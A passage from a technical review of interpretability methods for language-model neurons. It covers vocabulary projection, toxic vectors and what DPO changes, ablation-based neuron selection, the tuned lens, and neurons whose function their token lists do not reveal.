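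| Ten vectors chosen by automatic grade | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

The hand-picked vectors reduced toxicity the most, but they also worsened ordinary prediction the most. They removed 7.7 percentage points of toxic continuations for each point of perplexity they added, compared with 9.7 for self-debiasing and 2.8 for the automatically chosen vectors. A fairer test would adjust each method's strength until the perplexities were equal.

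The automatic rule was very lenient, so the large gap between the two sets of vectors is weak evidence that people select better than automatic rules do. The researchers graded the top 30 tokens of every vector for toxicity and drew ten vectors at random from those with a grade below 0.1. A vector whose top tokens were months or prepositions would pass. The rule therefore selected vectors that don't promote toxic words, whereas the researchers looked by hand for vectors that promote polite and peaceful ones. In a search, ranking high for the target therefore matters more than ranking low for its opposite.

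The automatically chosen vectors can serve as a rough random control. They lowered toxicity by 5.8 points, so clamping ten harmless vectors may have a small effect whatever they promote. But they could come from any layer, and their lengths may differ from those of the hand-picked vectors. A proper control would clamp many random sets of vectors from layers 14 to 23, with lengths matching those of the hand-picked ones. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 27.7-point reduction comes from the meaning of the promoted words and how much from disrupting the model's normal computation.

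The experiment also does not show whether GPT-2 normally uses these vectors to avoid toxic language. It set their activations to 3 on every token, which may be far from their usual values. Ablating the vectors and checking whether toxicity rises would test this.

### Toxic vectors and preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched instead for vectors that promote toxic language. They trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments, representing each comment by the average of GPT-2 Medium's last-layer states. The probe classified comments as toxic or harmless with 94% accuracy. They then ranked all the output vectors by cosine similarity with the probe and kept the top 128.

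The token lists of these vectors fit the target well. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 18 promotes "idiots" and "stupid", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". To test the layer 19 vector, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the stream at the last layer. The average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. After the change, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of a swear word.

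Subtracting a vector from the residual stream differs from ablating its neuron. Ablation removes whatever the neuron contributes to a particular prediction, which may be nothing. Lee and colleagues subtract a chosen amount of the vector at every position, even where the neuron is inactive. Their result shows that the direction affects toxicity, but not how much of the model's toxicity comes from that neuron.

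#### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues next trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the weights to make the preferred continuation in each pair more likely relative to the other, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and perplexity was 23.3.

Lee and colleagues found that the training hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic output vectors stayed essentially the same. A search for toxic vectors would therefore return nearly identical results before and after training, although the trained model is much less toxic. The toxic neurons became less active on the same prompts, which Lee and colleagues attributed to many tiny weight changes in earlier layers. Together, these changes shift the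 residual stream away from the inputs that activate those neurons.

They supported this explanation by reversing the effect. They took the seven neurons most similar to the probe and multiplied their input vectors by ten, so that the neurons responded more strongly. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and perplexity didn't rise.

#### The reanalysis by Yang and colleagues

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same model and probe, but switched off the neurons directly. They also tried activation patching, setting toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table includes the earlier subtraction for comparison.

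| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the layer 19 vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Ablate the 100 most toxic neurons | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| Ablate the 1,000 most toxic neurons | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Ablate the 100 most toxic with positive activations | 0.384 | 21.8 |
| Ablate the 1,000 most toxic with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| Give toxic neurons that DPO dampened their later activations | 0.335 | 21.7 |
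| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Ablating 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity less than ablating 100, probably because many vectors that promote toxic words usually have small negative activations. These vectors slightly reduce toxicity, and zeroing them removes that effect. When Yang and colleagues did not ablate these neurons, toxicity fell further. A test that ablates every vector with a high static score can therefore understate the importance of those with positive activations.

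No ablation came close to the effect of DPO. Yang and colleagues also questioned the reversal experiment. Doubling the seven input vectors raised toxicity to 0.487, above its level before DPO, so multiplying them by ten does far more than restore what the training had reduced. The reversal experiment shows that these neurons can make the model toxic, but not that DPO works mainly by making them less active.

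Yang and colleagues then estimated each neuron's share of the change by projecting its contributions before and after DPO onto the probe. Neurons whose contributions became less toxic lowered the total by 48.0. Other neurons' contributions became more toxic and offset most of this, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. Toxic neurons that had become less active accounted for 31.8% of the 48.0, or about 15.3, more than twice the net reduction.

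The share of DPO's effect that comes from dampening toxic neurons depends heavily on how it is measured. Patching these neurons produced 48% of DPO's drop in the toxicity score, while another version of the study, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, gives their share of the projected reduction as 4.9%. The estimates also treat a neuron as toxic if its output vector is even slightly aligned with the probe.

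The 2025 version uses a narrower definition, tests four models, and scores toxicity with a different automatic grader. In each model, the researchers took the 256 output vectors closest to the probe and patched their neurons to their average activations after DPO. They did the same with all neurons whose contributions had become less toxic.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
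|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Patch the 256 closest to the probe | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch all neurons that became less toxic | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons explained 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in the other two models. Neurons selected by their token lists explained less. GPT-4o judged whether any of a vector's top ten tokens were toxic, which left 59 neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 14 in Mistral. The 59 neurons explained 19.7% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, nearly as much as all 256. The 14 in Mistral explained only 0.6%, so most of the 256 neurons' effect in that model came from vectors without an obviously toxic token list.

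The neurons that became less toxic make up more than half of the neurons in each model. Yang and colleagues divide them into four groups by whether the output vector points towards or away from the probe and whether the activation is positive or negative. In Llama the groups are almost equal in size. Reversing the sign of a vector that points away from the probe and projecting it onto the vocabulary often gives a list of swear words.

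Patching all four groups reproduces DPO's effect or exceeds it in two of the models, partly because the researchers selected only neurons they knew had become less toxic. When they patched the omitted neurons, which had become more toxic, toxicity rose. This supports their claim that DPO combines opposing changes across most of the model.

The two teams no longer seriously disagree. Andrew Lee, first author of the 2024 study, is also a co-author of the 2025 paper, which calls the earlier explanation incomplete. The toxic vectors affect the output, and DPO makes their neurons less active, but that reduction is a small part of what DPO does in most of the models tested.

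The same kind of static score that identifies a few candidate vectors can also show which way to adjust hundreds of thousands of neurons that are too weak to matter alone. Yang and colleagues built a target vector by subtracting the average vector of five harmless words, such as "hello" and "peace", from that of five toxic words. They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced the neuron's contribution to the target. In Llama, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.258, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved.

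Both teams depend on the probe, whose direction may not be the one that most influences the output. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) trained probes to recognise the values expressed in a model's text. The probes classified the text very accurately, but adding their directions to the stream influenced the output less than adding the difference between the model's average states. Toxicity may also involve several directions. Yang and colleagues tried three in GPT-2 Medium and found that the same output vector often promoted one kind of toxicity and suppressed another.

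### Switching off the verification vectors

A test can also find that vectors influence a prediction without deciding it. In their 2025 study of self-verification, Lee and colleagues selected the 50 vectors per layer closest to a probe for correct answers in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on number puzzles. They zeroed these vectors, fewer than 1% of the model's total, on 300 correct solutions. In the last layer, 36, the probability that the model would write "this", as in "(this works)", fell from 0.98 to 0.70, though one caption in the paper gives 0.54. Either way, "this" remained the top token.

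The odds in favour of "this" fell from about 49 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a drop of roughly 3 in log odds, but "this" remained the top token because its initial probability was so high. The test sequence measures log probability because checking only the top token would miss the drop and suggest that the vectors don't matter.

The researchers had more success with attention heads. They identified 33 heads that attend to the target number in the prompt, and switching them off almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. Switching off just three of these heads was enough, and it also brought the activations of most of the leading verification vectors close to zero or below. The vectors therefore depend on the heads but carry only part of the information the heads supply.

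Lee and colleagues compared the heads with random sets of 33 and 3 heads, averaging five runs of each. They didn't make this comparison for the vectors, so it isn't clear how much of the fall from 0.98 to 0.70 would also occur with random vectors from the same layers.

Zeroing the vectors for both correct and incorrect answers disrupted verification more than zeroing only those for correct answers, even though the model had found a correct solution each time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the vectors for incorrect answers having small negative activations on correct solutions, which reverses them and makes them promote success. In a gated model, an ablation should therefore include candidates from both ends of the ranking.

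### Selecting neurons by their measured effect

Researchers can also ablate every neuron and rank them all by the effect, instead of ranking them by static score and testing only the best ones. This accounts for activations from the start, but it takes a lot of compute. Testing each of GPT-2 Large's 184,320 neurons on 2,000 sentences would take about 369 million runs of the model.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, reduce the computation by replacing the sentences with a single vector. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT-2 Large, they averaged the model's last-layer states over 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the result back into the model as if it were an input token. They then zeroed one neuron at a time and added up the absolute changes in the log probabilities of a list of hateful words. This takes one run per neuron, however many sentences are averaged.

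The method could use even less computation. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the output of the neuron's own layer, skipping the later layers, so it measures little more than the activation multiplied by the static score. A single run supplies all the activations, and the static scores come from the weights, so one run and one matrix multiplication per layer should give a similar ranking. The averaged vector is also an unusual input, because it comes from the end of the model and the first layers don't normally receive anything like it, so it would be safer to use activations on real sentences.

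Kavuri and colleagues compared their method with seven others. They ablated the ten neurons each method selected and measured the probability of the last token in ten hateful sentences. They counted the lowest probability as the best result.

| Selection method | Average probability of the last token |
|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.000005 |
| Measured effect on a single sentence | 0.100 |
| Activation size | 0.007 |
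| Activation times vector length | 0.396 |
| Projection of the neuron's contribution | 0.853 |
| Vector length | 0.987 |

NEAT has by far the strongest effect, but the resulting probability is suspiciously low. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give the right one a probability of 0.00002, about four times as high. A model that had lost only one concept should still do better than random on a sentence's last token, so ablating these ten neurons probably damaged the model's predictions in general. The comparison includes neither unrelated text nor random neurons, so it can't distinguish damage to a concept from general damage. The row for vector length does suggest that length alone doesn't make a vector important.

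The same method gave clearer results for gender. Kavuri and colleagues looked for neurons that affect words such as "he" and "king" more than words such as "she" and "queen", and for neurons that do the opposite. They then measured how often the model favoured the right set of words after a short biography.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
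| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Ablating each set of neurons mainly affects one group, whereas general damage to the model would probably affect both. Subtracting the effect on the opposite words probably helped, as it does when the target is the difference between two tokens. The result doesn't show that the neurons store the model's information about gender, because ablating a neuron that promotes "he" shifts the balance towards "she" in every biography. A model that always gave "she" the higher probability would produce the same pattern.

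In a further test on 561 sentence pairs about Indian society, the model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs. Ablating one male and one female neuron reduced this to 50.6%, which Kavuri and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is gone. But a damaged model that chose at random would also score about 50%, so this result needs a random control more than the others do.

These experiments don't show that selection by measured effect is more accurate than a static search, because Kavuri and colleagues didn't include a plain ranking by static score, and their measure gives higher scores for general damage. The computation each method needs is easier to compare, and is listed below for GPT-2 Large and 100 test sentences.

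| Selection method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Static score | 0 |
| Activation times static score | 100 |
| NEAT | 184,320 |
| Ablate the best 50 candidates one at a time | 5,000 |
| Ablate every neuron one at a time | 18.4 million |

For most searches, it makes sense to rank all neurons by activation times static score on relevant text, then ablate the top 50 one at a time. Also ablating 50 matched random neurons doubles the number of runs to 10,000, still about 1,800 times fewer than ablating every neuron would take. Only ablating every neuron can find those that affect the word mainly through later layers, because their static scores may be close to zero.

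## What the projection misses: early layers, indirect effects and other directions

A neuron with a static score of zero for a word can still determine whether the model predicts that word. The score measures only the direct effect, which is what the output vector itself contributes to the final sum. The vector is also part of the input to every later layer and may change what those layers output.

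### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a neuron adds *av* to the residual stream. The later attention and feed-forward layers then receive a different input, so their own outputs change by some amounts Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of a token with direction *u* changes by:

total effect = *a*(*u* · *v*) + *u* · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

The first term is the direct effect, and the rest is the indirect effect.

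In this toy model, the indirect effect determines the prediction. The stream starts as (1, 2, 0). The vocabulary has two tokens, " tea" with the direction (1, 0, 0) and " rain" with the direction (0, 1, 0). Neuron A in layer 1 has an activation of 1 and the output vector (0, 0, 1), so its static score is zero for both tokens. Neuron B in layer 2 uses ReLU and has the input vector (0, 0, 1) and the output vector (3, 0, 0).

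| | Stream after layer 1 | Activation of B | Final stream | Probability of " tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With neuron A | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | (4, 2, 1) | 88% |
| Without neuron A | (1, 2, 0) | 0 | (1, 2, 0) | 27% |

A search for " tea" returns neuron B but misses neuron A. A second search over the earlier layers, with B's input vector as the target, can find A. The dot product of A's output vector with B's input vector is 1, and multiplying this by B's static score of 3 gives A an indirect effect of 3. In a real model this product is only a rough estimate, because the stream is normalised before each layer, the activation function is nonlinear and A's output vector can reach the output by many other routes. Attention can also carry information from that vector to later positions, so a neuron that is active on one word may change a prediction several words later.

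A user can detect an indirect effect by comparing the neuron's total effect with its direct effect. Ablating the neuron in its own layer and recomputing the later layers gives the total effect. Subtracting *av* from the final stream, with everything else unchanged, gives the direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues summarise a similar comparison as 1 − direct effect / total effect, where each effect is the average absolute change in the model's prediction error. They used this ratio to study the final normalisation, but it also applies here. It is near 0 when the direct effect accounts for most of the change, near 1 when it accounts for almost none, and negative when later layers cancel part of the direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last feed-forward layer, where there are no later layers to change the result.

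### Early layers

The static score correctly measures a vector's direct effect at any depth, because the vector remains a term in the final sum. But a vector from layer 3 of 32 passes through 29 more layers, any of which can transform its content or cancel it.

Reading the top tokens as the vector's meaning also assumes that the layer uses the same directions as the output vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls this assumption the method's main limitation. According to the survey, it often holds for the residual stream, but it may be less accurate for components inside the attention and feed-forward layers, and for models whose representations rotate a lot from layer to layer.

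Some models clearly violate this assumption. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, in one example, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B's 32 layers. It was also unreliable on BLOOM, another open model.

Before a search, one can apply the logit lens to the model's states on ordinary text and note the layer where the readings start to resemble the final predictions. Token lists from earlier layers are less reliable. If the lists from a layer's real vectors are no easier to interpret than lists from random vectors, the layer's projections are probably meaningless. Misleading projections are harder to notice, because the list is coherent even though the neuron's activity is unrelated to whether the listed words come next.

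#### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a learned correction for this problem. For each layer, its developers train a matrix *A* and a vector *b* that translate the layer's state *h* before the usual readout:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*Ah* + *b*)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

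To apply the correction to an output vector *v*, one would use the matrix for the stream just after the neuron's layer and leave out *b*, which doesn't depend on the neuron. The corrected score is:

*u* · (*Av*) = (*A*ᵀ*u*) · *v*

The right-hand side, where *A*ᵀ is the transpose of *A*, shows that the output vectors can stay as they are. We only need to translate the target direction once per layer and then search as before.

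The corrected score estimates the vector's typical effect after later layers have processed it, rather than its direct effect, and the estimate rests on correlations. Suppose two directions always occur together in the training text, and later layers turn the first into " tea" and ignore the second. The translator can attribute the effect to either direction, or split it between them, and predict the output equally well. A neuron that writes only the second direction may then get a high score for " tea" even though it has no effect on that word. The tuned lens paper reports that the features with the most influence on the lens also influence the model, which suggests that such errors don't dominate. But the lens is trained on whole states, which look quite different from a single output vector.

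The sign of this problem is a candidate that scores well only after the correction and whose ablation leaves the word's probability unchanged.

#### What the early layers predict

Even with the tuned lens, readings from early layers are a poor guide to the model's final prediction. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, on passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The model later replaced about 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most common, the model replaced it almost every time.

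The lens may contribute to this pattern. It is trained to match the final probabilities, so when a state contains little information, its best prediction is common words. Gupta and colleagues report further tests of the lens, which they take as confirmation that its readings reflect what the early layers contain.

They also checked the lens against Pythia-6.9B's behaviour. They took the model's state from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. After an insertion in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered with a sentiment instead. This switch happened at close to the same layer where the lens showed that the model had narrowed its output to a set of possible answers.

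Function words and punctuation also reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives did. In multi-token answers such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the later ones. A search for " the" may therefore return useful vectors in layers where a search for " tea" doesn't.

### Models that share input and output embeddings

In a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, such as GPT-2 or Gemma 2, the vector that represents " tea" as the current word is also the direction that raises the logit for " tea" as the next word. At the position of " tea", the residual stream starts as this vector, plus any position information. An early neuron whose output vector matches " tea" may therefore be adding to the model's description of the current word. For example, it might be active on " chai" and add some of the vector for " tea" because the two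 words are related. Its direct effect still favours " tea" as the next word, but later layers may use the added information for something other than predicting " tea" and then remove it.

To tell whether the match concerns the input or the prediction, one can look at the positions where the neuron is active. It probably concerns the input if " tea" or a related word is usually the current token there, and the prediction if " tea" usually comes next. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, one can also project the vector with each matrix and compare the lists.

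Avrahamy and colleagues chose their test layers with this difference in mind. They consider early-layer projections valid in Gemma 2 because its input and output embeddings are shared, but in Llama 3.1 8B they focused on the middle and later layers. They also ran the faithfulness and matching tests at other layers for ROTATE, their method for splitting a neuron's vectors into vocabulary-aligned parts.

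| Model and test | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness | 47% | 46% | 45% | 46% | – | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | – | 50% | 49% | 71% | 58% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, matching | 41% | 56% | 44% | 60% | – | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, matching | – | 41% | 36% | 55% | 49% | – |

Faithfulness is about the same at every depth in Gemma, but in Llama it is clearly higher in layer 18 than in the early layers. This is consistent with shared embeddings making early layers easier to read, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it. Llama's early layers still score about twice the random baselines of 20% to 25%, so they contain some vocabulary-related structure. The tests used gate vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about output vectors.

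#### Are vectors readable in all layers?

The 2022 annotation study found recognisable themes in every layer of GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model. Later work is compatible with this finding but limits what it implies. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a theme in an early vector may concern the current word rather than the next one. In newer models, vocabulary kurtosis is low in most early layers, so vectors with a clear theme are probably rarer there.

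A readable list of top tokens doesn't show that those tokens become more likely by the end of the model. In the lower layers of the Wikipedia model, a vector's top token almost never matched the next word. The evidence supports reading early vectors as clues to what a layer represents, but gives much less support for treating them as vectors that promote a chosen word.

### Neurons that adjust confidence, track position or remove words

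Some neurons have a clear function that a list of their top tokens would not reveal. Entropy neurons, for example, lower the model's confidence through the final normalisation. They write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and every token direction, then took the variance of these similarities across tokens. An unusually long output vector with a very low variance indicates an entropy neuron.

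These neurons can have a large effect. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model is normally very confident during the repetition because it can copy from the first occurrence. When they held neuron 2,378 in the last layer at its average activation from the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had evidently been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, it slightly worsened correct predictions but reduced the loss on confident mistakes. For example, it reduced the loss when the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Skin Peeling and Mes".

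Token frequency neurons also adjust confidence, and their static scores are not close to zero. Their top-scoring tokens are hard to interpret because they are rare or common tokens with no shared meaning. These neurons can be recognized by a strong correlation between a neuron's scores and the logarithm of each token's frequency. The correlation can be negative, as it is for neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. This neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet raising its activation brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model otherwise predicting common tokens more often than they occur.

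#### Position

*Neurons in Large Language Models* describes neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text. The study covers Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover all possible positions, each active over its own ranges.

To find positional neurons, the researchers measured the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

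*I* = average over positions of [*f*ₚ log(*f*ₚ / *f*) + (1 − *f*ₚ) log((1 − *f*ₚ) / (1 − *f*))]

Here *f*ₚ is how often the neuron is active at position *p*, and *f* is how often it is active overall. *I* is 0 for a neuron that is equally active at every position, and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) for one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. The researchers counted a neuron as positional if *I* was above 0.05.

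Positional information is mainly useful to later layers, so there is no reason to expect a positional neuron's projection to give a coherent token list. A user can recognise such a neuron by plotting its activity against position for several kinds of text. The study used Wikipedia, mathematics and code, and the clearest positional neurons had the same pattern in all three. The larger OPT models rely less on positional neurons.

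#### Removing the current word

The stream at a position starts as a description of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Some neurons help by removing the current token. The OPT study first looked for neurons that respond to a particular word. To qualify, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 of these neurons, and most responded to variants of a single word.

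Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them and promote plausible next words. OPT uses ReLU, so a negative score for a token lowers that token's logit.

Vocabulary projection can detect this removal, because the removed words have negative scores and are often at the bottom of the list. A search that keeps only the highest scores misses it. A search by absolute value finds the neuron, but a reader might conclude that the neuron stops the model from predicting " tea", when it mainly removes a " tea" that has just occurred. Readers can recognize removal by checking whether the neuron's lowest-scoring tokens are also the ones that activate it.

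### Directions that steer without readable tokens

These neurons could be exceptions, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) presents broader evidence that a direction can change a model's answers without resembling them. Nadaf studied function vectors, which represent tasks such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. To build one, Nadaf averaged the model's state over 15 prompts with correct examples of the task and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

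The experiment covered 12 tasks, each phrased eight ways, in six models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Nadaf tried steering at several layers and strengths and kept the best accuracy. Steering counted as successful if that accuracy was above 10%. An answer counted as readable if, at some layer and without steering, the logit lens ranked the correct token among its top ten in more than 10% of cases.

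| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the answer was readable but steering failed. Cases where steering worked but the answer was not readable were more common, although both kinds were rare. The paper reports 10 cases of steering without readability in one table and 14 in another.

The most striking case is weaker than it looks. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 was 88% accurate, while the logit lens had the right token in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time. That peak came at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model was therefore not about to produce the expected token, so the lens wasn't missing an answer the model would otherwise have given. Steering also counted as a success if the answer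 appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token.

Nadaf's projections of the function vectors themselves are more relevant to a search. Even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct answers, depending on the model. A vector for capitals is an average over many countries, so it should not favour Paris over Rome, but one might expect it to favour the names of capitals in general. In Llama, the vector for naming a word's first letter did favour the right kind of token, as about 82% of its top tokens were single characters.

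Nadaf then tested whether the answers were present in a different coordinate system. A version of the tuned lens made only one of the 14 answers readable and raised the share of correct answers among the function vectors' top tokens only from 1.8% to 2.3%. But this version could only rescale and shift each entry of the stream, so it couldn't undo a rotation. A small neural network trained on the same states did better, recovering the answer in five of the ten cases in the table above.

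These results show that a direction can be important even when its token list is incoherent. They don't show how many single neurons work in the same way, because function vectors are differences between whole states. Steering worked best in fairly early layers, which leaves the rest of the model to turn the instruction into an answer. In the Instruct version of Mistral, the answers then became readable before the final layer. Adding the vector for the colours of objects raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%.

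If clamping a neuron changes a word's probability although the neuron's static score for that word is close to zero, this suggests an indirect effect. To check, one can add the vector that clamping adds just before the final normalisation instead of in the neuron's own layer. If the effect disappears, it depends on the later layers.

### Where the answer is written

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, proposes an explanation for why a model's earlier computation is hard to read as a prediction. Oskin trained nine models with the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, five of which were usable, then projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary and measured the angle between this projection and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the output points entirely towards the final prediction, and 90° means the output has no overall tendency towards that prediction.

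The angle for feed-forward outputs averaged about 85° (cosine similarity 0.09) in layers 1 to 7 and fell to about 55° (0.57) at the end. For attention outputs, it stayed between 75° and 96° in every layer. On average, the final top token ranked first from layer 9.2 of 12 onward, but at 39% of positions it took first place for the final time only in the last layer. The last feed-forward layer supplied about a third of the answer's logit.

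Oskin also asked whether the late layers rotate existing content towards the output directions or write the answer afresh. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change between layers 8 and 11, and 64% of the resulting state was new content. The stream also became 1.74 times as long, and a rotation can't change length. If larger models work similarly, a search for " tea" will mostly find the late neurons that write the word and miss the earlier ones that determine that tea is the right answer.

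The proposed reason for this separation is that attention blends information from different positions. If that information were already a prediction of the next word, attention would mix one position's prediction with another's. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention carries between positions by 10° towards the output directions. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without blending, the two rotations did nearly equal damage. This supports the explanation for attention, but feed-forward layers don't mix positions. Oskin infers that they avoid the output directions because they share a workspace with attention.

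Oskin overstates the case by describing this workspace as directions that the unembedding matrix discards. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found only about a dozen of 768 directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero, so most early content must change some logits, though not in favour of the final answer. A vector that promotes words for drinks will also be at nearly 90° to the final logits whenever the next word is " the". The angles describe whole layers, so single early vectors can still have readable token lists.

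Another of Oskin's experiments suggests that training a model to be readable at every layer wouldn't solve the problem. Six models trained with a penalty that pushed every layer's reading towards the final prediction kept nearly normal accuracy. But their feed-forward layers added an average of 9,103 to the answer's logit, compared with 255 before, and attention subtracted 8,113. Direct contributions far larger than their sum are a sign that components are cancelling one another, and that a high score for one component means little by itself.

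### The reply from the method's defenders

Avrahamy and colleagues, including Geva, accept that their method cannot capture confidence and positional neurons, because it looks only for features aligned with the vocabulary. But they argue that these features still account for "a substantial portion of neuron behavior". Their evidence is the matching test, in which the right description won 49% to 60% of the time in the four main layers, compared with 20% for guessing.

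Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the language model identified the right description in some cases and chose at random in the others, a score of 60% would mean that it identified about half of them, and the lowest score in the wider set of layers, 36% in layer 8 of Llama, would mean about a fifth. By this measure, the vocabulary-aligned parts explain a good deal in the best layers and much less elsewhere. The test also used only texts among the 1,000 that activated each neuron most.

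The reply is weaker for output vectors because the matching test examines what activates a neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues explain that they couldn't run it on output vectors because all the parts contribute whenever the neuron is active. Their ablations of output vectors don't show how much of the neuron's influence on real predictions the parts explain. A more relevant test would compare the direct and total effects of a random sample of neurons from every layer.
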